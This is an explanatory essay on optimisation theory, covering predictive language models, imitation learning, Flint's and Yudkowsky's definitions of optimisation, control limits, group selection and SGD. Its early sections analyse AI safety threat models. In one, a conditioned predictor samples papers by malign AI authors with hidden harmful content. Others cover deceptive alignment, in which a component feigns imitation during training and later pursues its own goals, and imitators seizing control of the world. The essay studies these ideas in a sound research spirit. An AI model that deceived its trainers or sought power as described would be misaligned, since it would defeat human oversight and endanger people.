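AI systems already write some of the text in our world, so a language model could predict the output of an agent with aims even without simulated universes. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, treats a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" would show. The camera is the whole procedure that turns events in the world into text on the internet and then into training data. A prompt conditions the model on the camera having recorded certain words.

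To continue the text, such a model has to infer what sort of world would have produced it. This means inferring past events as well as future ones. If somebody discovers buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably already there yesterday. Similarly, if the prompt implies that a brilliant paper exists, the model has to infer who or what could have written it.

Hubinger and colleagues suppose that the model is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and doesn't choose one output to make later predictions easier. They say a purely predictive model of this kind wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, though it might if it were predicting an agent that would.

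The effect of asking for something impressive follows from Bayes' theorem. In an invented example, a user asks a model for a research paper. The base distribution is the model's beliefs about which papers could match the prompt, with 99% written by people and 1% by AI systems.

| The user asks for | Human papers that qualify | AI papers that qualify | Bits of selection | Share of qualifying papers by AI |
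|---|---|---|---|---|
| a competent paper | 10% | 10% | 3.3 | 1% |
| an excellent paper | 0.1% | 1% | 9.8 | 9.2% |
| a solution to a famous problem | 0.00001% | 0.1% | 16.6 | 99.0% |

In the last row, an AI-written paper is 10,000 times as likely as a human-written one to qualify, so the prior odds of 1 to 99 become about 101 to 1 in favour of an AI author. If one in ten of those AI authors would hide something harmful in its paper, and these papers qualify as often as other AI papers, the chance of getting a harmful paper rises from 0.1% in the first row to 9.9% in the last, even though the model itself is no more directed at causing harm.

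The danger comes from requests that people could almost never fulfil but an AI could fulfil more often. Rarity alone doesn't cause it, just as the combination to a safe wasn't dangerous merely because it was rare.

Hubinger and colleagues hope to avoid this by conditioning the model carefully, so that it predicts people instead of malign AIs. For example, the user could ask for a paper from before AI systems were able to write papers. Suppose that 10% of human papers carry such a date, that one AI paper in 10,000 carries one falsely, and that among papers of each kind the date is unrelated to quality. The AI share in the last row then drops from 99% to about 9%. It doesn't drop to zero because the user can condition only on what the camera records, which is the date on the page, and that date may be false. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about web addresses and other labels, which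 can be fake or mistaken.

They conclude that careful conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. The table is consistent with that limit, since the AI share stays low as long as people can do the work reasonably often. Their conclusion also assumes that the model is a predictor. They list several alternatives, including a loose collection of heuristics and a deceptive agent, and they are unsure how well "predictor" describes models trained further on human feedback.

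### Imitating people

A system that predicts only people might avoid the problem. Cohen and Hutter argue in *AI Magazine* (November 2025) that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and training pushes the system towards good imitation.

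Besides Christiano's argument, Cohen and Hutter reject five others, three of which involve a component inside the imitator that pursues its own goals. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about. The component that makes these decisions would have accuracy as its goal and might seize resources to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter answer that this component's choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation. The simplest model of those choices therefore assumes that their effects end when the computation does, and a component with that model has no reason to try to influence the world.

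In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning is far from optimal. They also rely on Soares's distinction between describing a plan and carrying it out, because nothing would lead a system that imitates humans to carry out a plan it describes unless a human would do so.

The third argument comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. In this scenario, a component with its own goals imitates people during training so that training doesn't change it, then acts on those goals later. Cohen and Hutter object that the original examples concerned reinforcement learning, and that the component has no need to believe in a world that outlasts the next training step. They also argue that training would gradually remove the component, because its only useful job is to approve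 the output of whatever part does the imitating, and a fixed "yes" would work just as well. They admit that this last point depends on the design of the network and isn't conclusive.

The remaining arguments concern what an imitator would learn from its examples. David Krueger proposed that "achieve X optimally" may be a simpler description of some behaviour than "achieve X as a human would", so the imitator might learn the former. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever pursued a goal by taking over the world first, so the two descriptions are easy to distinguish using the data. Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to believe it is continuing the story of a superintelligence. The reply is that a human author can describe a character who takes over the world, but can't write a plan that would really work.

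That reply works as long as the imagined author is human. But if the prompt implies that the plan worked, a human author becomes very improbable, as in the last row of the table. A model could then infer that an AI wrote the text, even if people wrote everything about AI in its training data.

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of Cohen and Hutter's paper agreed with its conclusion but found the argument weak. He pointed out that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what a person would do with that ability. He expected imitators to be safe because they wouldn't have godlike powers. Another participant answered that wealth brings diminishing returns, and that few people would want $10 trillion without broad consent. The first reader said he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted it. He is right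 about the historical record, but the paper also relies on the claim that few people would accept extinction, and he was "pretty confident" of something close to that himself.

The case for imitation doesn't apply to a model that developers then train for reward, even if they penalise it for moving away from the imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) examine this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, where the imitator is a Bayesian predictor of a trustworthy person. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor is uncertain what that person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. Training for reward can then favour those actions with only a modest increase in KL divergence from the predictor, so a model that stays close to the predictor can still act unlike the person.

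Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about pure imitation is compatible with the warning in *Conditioning Predictive Models* because the two concern different base distributions. If the base distribution contains only human authors, no request can make the predictor produce the work of a hostile AI. But if one author in a hundred is an AI, a request for sufficiently impressive work can make it almost certain that the author is an AI. The predictor only samples in both cases, so it is not itself an adversary, but an author whose work it samples could be.

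## Bottle caps, valleys and thermostats: what counts as optimisation

The Outcome Pump and best-of-n sampling both draw outcomes and keep the ones that pass a test or score well. Many ordinary things also end up in a narrow range of states without drawing or testing anything. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, a tree grows to its full height, and water stays in a capped bottle. Researchers try out definitions of optimisation on such things because people have fairly firm opinions about them. Most people would say that builders putting up a house are optimising something and that a bottle cap isn't. According to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, no formal definition has yet been accepted, and people mostly feel they know optimisation when they see it.

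### Counting bits in a valley

Yudkowsky's 2008 measure is the base probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one, converted into bits. Suppose a valley is 1,000 metres wide with its lowest point in the middle, and a ball comes to rest one metre west of that point. The number of bits depends on how we rank the possible resting places and how likely we thought each one was beforehand.

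| Better places are those | Base distribution | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearer the lowest point | the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in the valley | 0.2% | 9.0 |
| further east | the same | about 50% | 1.0 |
| nearer the lowest point | the beliefs of someone who knows that balls roll downhill | 99% | 0.01 |

The ball's path is the same in every row. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky takes the ranking from the preferences of the agent or process, and suggests that one could count the outcomes if the set is finite. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that this isn't fully rigorous. A one-in-a-million solution would take about a million random tries to match, but "random try" can be defined in different ways. For the ball, it could mean putting the ball down somewhere at random, which gives 9 bits, or putting it down at random and then waiting,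 which gives almost none.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* took this to an absurd conclusion. A program can now play provably correct draughts from the opening position, as mechanically as water runs downhill, so playing draughts would seem to take no optimisation power.

In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that some definitions of optimisation would count a bottle cap as an optimiser. The cap keeps the water molecules in the bottle when they could otherwise end up anywhere in the room, so it leaves far fewer possible arrangements. Suppose a half-litre bottle stands in a room of 50 cubic metres, and the base distribution makes each molecule equally likely to be anywhere in the room. Keeping one molecule in the bottle then counts as log₂ 100,000, or 16.6, bits of optimisation. Half a litre of water has about 1.7 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the cap scores nearly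 3 × 10²⁶ bits, compared with at most about 30 for an Outcome Pump that breaks down once in a billion runs.

The arrangement really is that improbable under that base distribution, but an improbable result doesn't seem to be enough for optimisation. Filan's other example was a person's liver. Nobody earns much without one, so a healthy liver makes a high income far more probable, yet it would be odd to say that the liver optimises for income. Filan later explained that he thinks a liver does optimise something, though not income, because it performs its tasks reliably and helps to keep the body stable.

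### Recovering from a disturbance

In 2020 Alex Flint, another AI safety researcher, proposed a definition that puts less weight on how improbable the result is. He calls a system optimising if it tends to evolve from any configuration in a broad set (the basin of attraction) towards a smaller target set, even when something disturbs it on the way. The definition applies to a whole physical system, so we don't have to say which part does the optimising and which part is optimised.

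One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess x, works out the slope of (x² − 2)² at that point, and moves the guess a little way downhill. With a step size of 0.05, a guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.334, then 1.393, and continues towards 1.414. If somebody overwrites the guess with 1 while the program is running, the next few steps bring it back towards 1.414, whereas most programs would not recover from such interference.

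The basin is smaller than Flint's account suggests, because the function has a second minimum at minus the square root of two. With the same step size, a guess overwritten with 3 moves to −1.2 and then towards −1.414. Flint does say that every basin has an edge, beyond which the system no longer heads for the same target.

The definition gives these results for five physical systems.

| System | Basin of attraction | Target set | What follows a disturbance | Optimising system? |
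|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | the ball anywhere in the valley | the ball at the bottom | pushed uphill, it rolls back | yes |
| Satellite | nearby orbits | one particular orbit | after a nudge, it stays in a new orbit | no |
| Tree | any living tree, including a seed | a full-grown tree | after losing a branch, it grows more | yes |
| Capped bottle | water inside | water inside | a molecule placed outside stays outside | no |
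| House under construction | builders, materials and a blueprint in any workable arrangement | a house that matches the blueprint | if a wall disappears overnight, the builders replace it | yes |

The capped bottle does not count as optimisation because its target set is no smaller than its basin, so the water just stays where it was. Billiard balls do not count because their final arrangement, however improbable, would probably be different if we moved one ball while they were rolling.

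The ball in the valley counts as optimisation only weakly, because a small fence would stop it. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom would also get it past fences, so Flint counts the larger system as more robust. But a tiny change to the robot's memory may disable it, or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls this second possibility retargetability. A plain valley lacks it, because no tiny change would make balls collect at the top. Flint suggests that retargetability may be close to what we mean by an agent.

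A tree is robust without a separate engine of this kind. Its DNA resembles one, but every cell has a copy, and the DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Flint's answer about the liver is similar. The person and the economy around them form an optimising system, but he thinks asking whether the liver does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This seems right when the goal is the person's income. It is less convincing in general, because Filan's point about the liver's own tasks makes sense, and one can apply Flint's test to the liver and the blood flowing through it.

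### The size of the basin and the choice of target

A critic at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory complained that Flint gives no rule for how large the two sets should be. Suppose a bottle in a sealed room has a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Sooner or later, every molecule outside will hit the cap and go in. This is an optimising system if the basin includes arrangements with water outside the bottle, but not if we define the basin as all arrangements with the water inside, even though the bottle behaves the same either way.

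One can repair this by always taking the largest set from which the system reaches its target, so that the one-way cap passes and the ordinary cap still fails. The choice of target is harder to settle. The critic notes that a satellite in low orbit is a very good optimising system if the target is a heap of scorched junk on the Earth's surface, because air resistance will bring it down from almost any low orbit. If the satellite has thrusters to correct its course, it is also an optimising system for a particular orbit. The choice of target determines whether air resistance or the thrusters count as the disturbance.

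This isn't a serious fault if we always say what a system optimises for, as we already have to do with Yudkowsky's ranking. A more serious objection applies to any measure of optimisation that compares the two sets. Suppose we add 100 binary variables to a system's description, with a rule that sets them all to zero at every step. The basin becomes 2¹⁰⁰ times as large, while the target set stays the same size. Any system could gain 100 bits this way without doing anything more impressive. The commenter who raised this objection thought that a preference for simple descriptions might exclude such padding, but that the result would still depend on a prior.

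The same problem arises in physics. The entropy of a closed system doesn't fall, so if we count every microscopic arrangement, the target set can't be smaller than the basin. When the ball comes to rest, its energy has become heat, and there are vastly more ways to distribute that heat among the molecules of the valley. The target set is small only if we count the ball's positions and ignore the molecules. Flint considers a related worry, that every isolated system eventually runs down, and suggests assuming an outside power source or setting a time limit, but we would still have to decide which features to count.

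The definition also excludes some systems that plainly count as optimisers. One critic described a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position, and that stops trying as soon as anyone moves a piece. Its target set is the same as its basin, so the definition excludes it for the same reason it excludes the bottle cap, however cleverly the AI keeps people away from the board.

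Other optimisers fail the test of recovering from a disturbance because they don't work by successive steps. To minimise (x − 3)², a program can follow the slope downhill, or it can set the derivative 2(x − 3) to zero and solve for x by algebra. Both methods give 3, but the second has no running estimate to disturb. If we replace the 3 in the problem with a 5, both methods return 5. This tests whether the answer changes with the problem, which is closer to retargetability than to recovery from a disturbance.

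### Selecting among candidates and steering one course of events

The algebra program and a thermostat have so little in common that the word "optimiser" may not suit both. Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use the word for two kinds of process. A selection process can produce any candidate, find out how good it is, and try another, and only its final choice matters. A control process can't go back and try an alternative. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer by partial feedback during its only flight, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

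In selection, the candidates and their scores are explicit, so we can compare the output with a random candidate, but in control we have to imagine what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a thermostat holds a room at 20 °C in winter. We could compare it with no heating or with a heater that switches on and off at random, and neither comparison is the correct one. Without heating, the room would be near freezing and almost never reach 20 °C, so the thermostat applies many bits of optimisation. With the random heater, the room might be within a degree of 20 °C for 30% of the time, so the thermostat applies about 1.7 bits.

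Demski arranges several devices by how much they resemble agents. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators. A thermostat senses an error and corrects it, and one can imagine similar devices that don't represent the target anywhere. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat. A guided missile may use a simple model to track its target, but it probably calculates its course from a formula, so a definition that requires internal search would exclude it, as it would the plant. Demski thinks devices begin to resemble agents at some point before they begin to search.

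The boundary between selection and control isn't exact. Perfect feedback isn't enough to make a process selection, because a thermostat could have a perfect thermometer and still be a controller. Demski also doesn't think it is enough that earlier choices don't change later ones. That is true of a gambler choosing between slot machines with fixed odds, but he counts this as control because the gambler pays for every pull. He thinks it works better to ask whether only the end result counts or every step does, but he isn't satisfied with that either. He also considers whether the two terms describe ways of analysing a process instead of types of process. A chess program steers a single real game, and it chooses each move by trying out many imaginary ones.

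The Outcome Pump is a selection process by these criteria. It lets a course of events run, evaluates it fully and discards it if it fails, and nothing from a discarded attempt affects the next one. Unusually, its candidates are real events, which ordinarily only a controller can influence. A missile needs sensors because it flies once. If an unguided rocket hits the target once in 1,000 launches, the pump can reset until it hits, which takes about 10 bits of selection. A witness to the surviving launch would see an unguided rocket hit its target by luck. On one reading, resets never actually happen, so the pump makes no attempts and only filters whole histories. Demski gives a filter as the most basic example of selection.

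The pump and its surroundings also count as an optimising system under Flint's definition, as long as we include the resets. If a gust of wind blows the rocket off course, the pump discards that launch, but nothing in the surviving history corrects the rocket's course.

### Optimisation without agents

Alex Altair, who works on the theory of agents, builds on Yudkowsky's measure in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). He starts with a set of states, a rule for how one state leads to the next, an ordering of the states, and a probability distribution that represents someone's uncertainty about them. The ordering doesn't have to reflect anyone's preferences or specify how much better one state is than another. Altair calls Yudkowsky's measure the absolute optimisation of a state.

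Absolute optimisation is a strange measure of what a process has done, since half of all randomly chosen states score at least one bit. Altair therefore puts more weight on relative optimisation, the difference between the scores of two states. A ball that starts 100 metres from the lowest point of the valley already has 2.3 bits, because only a fifth of the valley is at least as close. When it stops one metre away it has 9.0 bits, so rolling downhill added 6.6 bits.

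This answers the bottle-cap objection. The cap's 3 × 10²⁶ bits are all absolute optimisation. Its relative optimisation is zero, because the water was in the bottle to begin with and stays there. But the AI that guards a chess set also scores zero. We can credit the guard only if we compare the outcome with what would have happened without it, and that comparison gives the cap its enormous score again.

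When a reader remarked that a solar flare would probably qualify as optimisation under these criteria, Altair agreed. He deliberately separates optimisation from agency. Optimisation is the weaker notion and includes balls rolling into basins, while agents are a special type of optimiser. He expects the really dangerous AI systems to be agents, but he wants to understand the general case first. *Defining optimization* takes the same position on attractors, the states that a system settles into. On this usage, the Outcome Pump is an optimiser, but that is very little evidence about whether it has aims.

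Altair also describes a problem with choosing the ordering. After watching any system, we can choose an ordering that ranks what actually happened first. If we toss a coin 100 times and rank the resulting sequence first, with all others equal, the coin has achieved 100 bits of optimisation under that ordering. Altair considers the problem important but thinks he has solved it elsewhere. *Defining optimization* expresses doubt that it is a serious challenge, but says a good definition should clarify the matter.

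One possible remedy is to subtract the length of the ordering's description from the score. Writing down the sequence takes about 100 bits, which cancels its score of 100 bits. "More heads is better" is a much shorter description, so a run of 100 heads would keep most of its score. The exact length depends on the language used, as with the complexity of wishes. Another remedy is to fix the ordering first and then check whether new tosses score well on it. Flint's definition already gives some protection, because a system that we disturb and let run again will usually miss a target chosen after the event, as with the billiard balls.

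### How much a controller has to know

The ball gets to the bottom of the valley without any information about where it started, but a thermostat that can't measure the temperature is useless. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a theorem about this difference. It measures control by the loss of entropy, which is the uncertainty about a system's state:

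H(X) = −the sum over x of P(x)·log₂ P(x).

A fair coin has one bit of entropy and a coin that always lands heads has none. Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards, and C the action. The mutual information I(X;C) is the amount by which knowing the action reduces our uncertainty about X. The theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C),

where B is the largest drop in entropy that any blind controller could achieve, from any starting distribution. A blind controller chooses its action without regard to the state. To remove more entropy than that, a controller needs at least one bit of information about the system for each extra bit.

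In the simplest example, the system is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. A blind controller cannot reduce the switch's entropy, because both positions remain equally likely after a flip, so B is zero. If the controller can sense the position and flips the switch only when it is at 1, the switch always ends at 0, and one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. If the sensor is right only 90% of the time, the switch ends at 0 with probability 0.9. Its entropy falls by 0.53 bits, from 1 to 0.47, and the information in the action is also 0.53 bits, so the controller again reaches the limit.

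If the controller also has a third action, which sets the switch to 0 whatever its position, then even a blind controller can remove the whole bit, and the theorem no longer requires any information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), call such actions dissipative, because they send several states to fewer. A valley is dissipative in the same way, because a ball released from many different positions ends up in fewer.

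The requirement is stricter for chaotic systems. Suppose every available action doubles the width of the range the system might be in. A blind controller then loses at least one bit at every step, and any controller needs to obtain one bit per step to stop the range from growing.

*Proof Explained*, an exposition from December 2025, goes through the proof. Look only at the cases in which a controller with sensors chooses one particular action. Its choice reveals something about the state, so the starting distribution in these cases is narrower than before. From then on, the controller does exactly what a blind controller would do if it always took that action and started from the narrower distribution. The drop in entropy from there is at most B. Averaging over the actions gives

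H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ B,

where the bar means that we know the action. Adding H(X) − H(X|C), which is the mutual information, gives H(X) − H(X′|C) ≤ B + I(X;C). The final entropy can only be higher for someone who doesn't know the action, so the theorem follows.

The proof shows why B has to cover every starting distribution. In one of the exposition's examples, a computer holds a string of five binary digits and the controller enters another. If they match, the computer's string becomes 00000. Otherwise it becomes a random string other than 00000. Suppose the computer starts with one of two strings, each equally likely. A controller that knows which string it is removes one bit of entropy. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time, which raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 3.5. One bit of information therefore leaves the final entropy about 3.5 bits lower than acting blindly from the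 same start. The theorem still holds because a blind controller does better from a different start. If there is only one possible string, a blind controller can enter it and leave the entropy at zero, so B is zero.

The one-for-one exchange also depends on measuring control by entropy. A researcher conjectured that each bit of observation could add at most one bit of steering, where steering means how much one can learn about the controller's goal from the outcome. As a counterexample, suppose a machine will print any million-bit message, but only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. A controller that sees the password can choose all million bits of output, while one that has to guess it will almost never get its message printed.

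### Information without an inner model

We can use the theorem to infer from visible results that a successful controller's actions are correlated with the state of the world, but not that the controller contains a model of the world. This correlation is the mutual information, and a bent strip of metal in a thermostat can supply it. The original machine that redraws until it gets the right result is another example. Suppose it tosses a fair coin and, if the coin lands tails, tosses it once more. Heads then has a probability of 75%, and the entropy has fallen by 0.19 bits. A blind machine with the same two options could not reduce the entropy at all, so this one must have used information about the coin. It got that information by looking at the coin before deciding whether to toss again, but it has no model of coins.

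Information does not guarantee success either. If the string example is changed so that a mismatch leaves the computer's string as it was, a controller that sees all five digits and always enters the opposite ones has five bits of information but removes no entropy. The theorem's limit can also be loose. A controller that sees the first four digits and always guesses a 1 for the last has four bits of information and removes 2.17 bits of entropy from a random string. The best blind controller can remove one bit, so the theorem implies only that this controller has at least 1.17 bits of information.

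Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome is the goal. If someone reverses the wiring in the switch example, the switch always ends at 1 instead of 0, and the controller removes as much entropy as before. Or suppose it rains half the time, and a person has to go out with an umbrella when it rains and without one when it's dry. Someone who gets this right 99% of the time must be checking the weather. But someone who never goes out always fails, and this predictable outcome removes a full bit of entropy without using any information about the weather, so the theorem can't establish that the first person knows anything. An extension from 2026 replaces entropy with the KL divergence from a desired distribution of outcomes. It gives a positive lower bound on the information in this case, though it needs a correction term.

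Even with that change, the information is about the system's state. A controller also needs to act in ways that suit how the system works, such as turning the heating up when the room is cold. *Proof Explained* leaves open whether a similar theorem could show that a controller has modelled how the system works, and whether the result extends to systems where the controller must remember earlier states.

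## Natural selection and gradient descent

Unlike a thermostat, natural selection doesn't sense anything. It doesn't plan either, yet it has produced eyes and wings that look designed. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, changes a network's weights a little at a time in whichever direction most reduces its errors, without taking later changes into account. Both are powerful searches without foresight. Whether such a search has a goal is a separate question from whether the things it produces have goals.

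In its simplest form, natural selection is a kind of conditioning. Suppose several types of organism breed true. Let P(x) be the share of type x in the population and f(x) the average number of its offspring that survive. Its share in the next generation is

P(x)·f(x) / Z,

where Z makes the shares sum to one. This is the redrawing machine's formula, with surviving offspring in place of the chance of acceptance. After n generations the factor is f(x)ⁿ, or exp(n·ln f(x)), so each generation raises β by one, with ln f as the score. A type that starts as one organism in a million and leaves 10% more offspring than the rest makes up half the population after about 145 generations. The base distribution consists of the types that already exist, and mutation adds to it.

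### Beetles selected for small populations

The biologists in Yudkowsky's essay on wishes expected group selection, the survival and spread of some populations at the expense of others, to make animals restrain their breeding. But within each population, animals that hold back leave fewer offspring than neighbours that don't. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), another essay by Yudkowsky, describes how the biologist Michael Wade created in the laboratory the extreme conditions under which group selection could outweigh this disadvantage.

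In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) counted the adults in each population of flour beetles every 37 days and chose which populations would found the next round. He favoured large populations in one series and small ones in another. In a control series, where selection acted only between individuals, the populations shrank. After nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

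The small populations were small partly because the beetles ate more of each other, not because they had become restrained breeders. Goldsby and colleagues note that cannibalism rose in the series selected for small populations and fell in the series selected for large ones. Yudkowsky emphasises the rise, but the fall is just as informative. Flour beetles were cannibals before Wade began, so selection made an existing behaviour more or less common, depending on whether it favoured fewer or more adults.

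Cannibalism was also an easy trait to select. *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior* (Giray, Luyten and colleagues, 2001) describes strains of a related flour beetle with high and low rates of cannibalism. The strains stayed different for more than two decades without artificial selection, and the behaviour has large effects on population size. A cannibal also has an advantage over its neighbours, so in the series selected for small populations, selection between groups and selection between individuals both favoured cannibalism. Restraint, such as laying fewer eggs, had to overcome selection between individuals because it puts a beetle at a disadvantage.

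Someone could have predicted the result by listing the ways a population can stay small and weighting each by how common it was and how much it benefited the individual. The biologists had overlooked the unattractive ways. A search therefore doesn't need to be cunning to find solutions its observers never considered, as long as its base distribution differs from theirs.

William Muir's work with laying hens shows how much the choice of score matters. When he bred from the most productive hen in each cage, egg production fell, because a hen could lay more eggs than her cage-mates by attacking them. When he bred from the most productive cages instead, production rose by 160% in six generations, according to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* adds that mortality among the group-selected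 hens fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. The first method is a clear case of score exploitation, because it rewarded hens for harming others, even though they weren't trying to deceive Muir.

Selection doesn't always find a solution. Dimond (2014), in *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, housed parasitic wasps in groups of five females and selected for larger populations. He expected a response like that of Wade's beetles, but population size didn't increase, although the sex ratio changed. Theorists have also underestimated group selection. Prosocial World, which advocates group selection, points out that early models assumed single genes for selfishness or altruism. Real interactions within groups are more complicated and make the groups differ more, which gives selection more variation to act on. Lecture notes from the University of Utah also say that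 beetles respond more strongly than models predict, but add that most biologists doubt group selection is important in nature.

### Selective and predictive optimisation

Wade wanted small beetle populations, and the ones he kept were those in which the beetles ate eggs and larvae more often. The beetles themselves presumably did not want small populations. The 2026 essay *Optimisation* warns against confusing two explanations for why something reliably achieves an outcome. Predictions about how to achieve the outcome may guide its behaviour, or a process may have selected the behaviour because it achieved the outcome. A hacker who breaks into a secure system is an example of the first, and bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic are an example of the second.

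The distinction affects what we should expect in new circumstances. A hacker can look for another way in when the security system changes, but a resistant bacterium won't search for a new defence when the antibiotic changes, though its descendants may acquire one. In the essay's human example, people use contraceptives and eat too much ice cream because selection gave them drives that once promoted reproduction and no longer reliably do. The distinction also affects judgements of intent, since a selected system needn't intend the outcome it consistently reaches. Such a system may result from a great deal of search even if it does hardly any computation itself.

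Many cases are mixed, and the essay's examples include people breeding dogs and humans evolving to be good liars. But a footnote also counts behaviour as predictive if a predicting entity crafted it, which conflates the process that makes a thing with the thing itself. It is clearer to consider the two separately.

| What makes it | What results | Does the maker predict? | Does the result predict? |
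|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | a resistant bacterium | no | no |
| Natural selection | a human liar | no | yes |
| A genetic engineer | a modified crop | yes | no |
| A programmer | a Connect Four program that looks ahead | yes | yes |

The last column matters more for predicting how a system will generalise. The engineer could have adapted the crop's strategy to an unexpected drought, but that doesn't mean the crop will adapt it on its own.

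Selection has an advantage over prediction because it can use consequences that have already happened. A child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts, without working out the effect on its future fertility. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* explains that selection has, in effect, already done that calculation by favouring ancestors who felt pain. It argues that selection has far more time, data and computing power than its products have when they act, so rules of thumb are usually more efficient for the products. A commenter agreed about familiar situations but thought explicit reasoning would work better in new ones.

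Commenters disagreed about how strong natural selection is. If half of all children die before they can reproduce, their deaths supply at most one bit of selection per generation. One participant added 26.5 bits for choosing the best of 100 million sperm, though he admitted that much of this was noise, and reached a generous total of 75 bits. He thought he could exceed this a thousandfold in a day of programming. His comparison measures how severe each test is, but not how much it reveals. Another participant replied that evolution tests a whole organism in a complex environment, and that no programmer can apply 75 bits of selection in a day to brain designs based on how well they produce intelligence.

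### Whether gradient descent selects anything

*Optimisation* classifies gradient descent as selective. A commenter objected that natural selection starts with a varied population and removes some of it, whereas gradient descent has no pool of candidates, rejections or competition. The commenter cited work in which evolutionary methods changed a language model's behaviour differently from gradient descent, so the distinction may matter in practice.

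One reply was that gradient descent selects among all the small steps it could take, using the local slope as the test. This describes the result correctly, but gradient descent calculates the direction of its step without trying the others, much as the algebra program in the previous section calculated its answer. In a network with a million weights, a random step typically changes the error by about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it increases the error. Finding a step even half as good as the gradient step by random trial would take more than 10⁶²⁰⁰⁰ attempts.

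Another commenter pointed out that a standard model of natural selection is itself a gradient flow, meaning the population moves in the steepest uphill direction on a suitable measure. But the model describes a changing mixture of types, whereas ordinary training changes a single network, with each version replacing the one before it. A third suggestion was that training selects among small circuits that the network contains by chance before training starts, which would supply the missing candidates. A reader replied that, as far as they knew, this was false.

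The objection is therefore right about the mechanism, but it doesn't make gradient descent predictive in the essay's sense, because calculating a slope requires no forecast of what the finished network will do. Natural selection and gradient descent both improve a score by local changes without foresight, so a network trained to get high scores needn't want what its training selected for, any more than a beetle from a small population does.

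### Whether gradient descent samples

Even if gradient descent has no pool of candidates, one can still ask whether its results resemble random draws from one. Researchers usually study stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. The batches add noise, so two runs can end with different parameters.

In 2017, two groups asked when this noise would turn SGD into a sampler. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) treats SGD with a constant step size as a process that approaches an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the weights it visits approximate a Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights after updating on the data. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample properly only if the noise were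 equally strong in every direction and stayed the same throughout. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee either condition. Langevin sampling deliberately adds the right noise, but *MCMC* (2025) still distinguishes it from SGD because SGD aims for a single best set of weights.

Many sets of weights make a network behave identically, so SGD might sample functions rather than weights. A function here is the network's complete pattern of answers. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues estimated how often SGD arrived at each function that fits the training data perfectly. They then estimated how often rejection sampling, which draws weights at random and keeps only networks that fit perfectly, would produce the same function. The two probabilities correlated strongly. The researchers concluded that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser" and isn't the main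 reason networks prefer simple functions that generalise.

Later researchers called a related idea the volume hypothesis. Among all the weights that fit the training data, it holds, those that generalise well simply take up much more room. Redrawing weights until a network fits should then work about as well as training. Suppose a random draw has probability p of producing the correct function, and call a function bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of new examples wrong. A bad function fits D training examples by luck with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴰ. The average chance that redrawing ends with a bad function is therefore at most

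(1 − ε)ᴰ / p.

If p is one in a million and ε is 10%, this bound is about one in 50 million with 300 examples. With 30 examples it exceeds one, so it guarantees nothing. Redrawing needs enough data to rule out networks that fit the examples by luck, and it needs more data if the correct function is rarer.

The amount of data may explain why recent tests disagreed. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random networks that fitted up to 32 examples, and these generalised worse than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and a method from molecular physics to estimate how much of parameter space each kind of solution occupies. In many of their cases, typical solutions generalised at least as well as those found by SGD. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) examined amounts of data between those used in the two studies.

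They used small image classifiers in which every weight was either 1 or −1. Redrawing would have taken too long, so they ran a random walk that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They worked out how many networks have each combination from the corrections needed to keep the walk evenly spread. Gradient descent used all the training images at every step. For their simplest network, the test accuracies on two sets of images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, were as follows.

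| Training images | Digits: typical random fit | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical random fit | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
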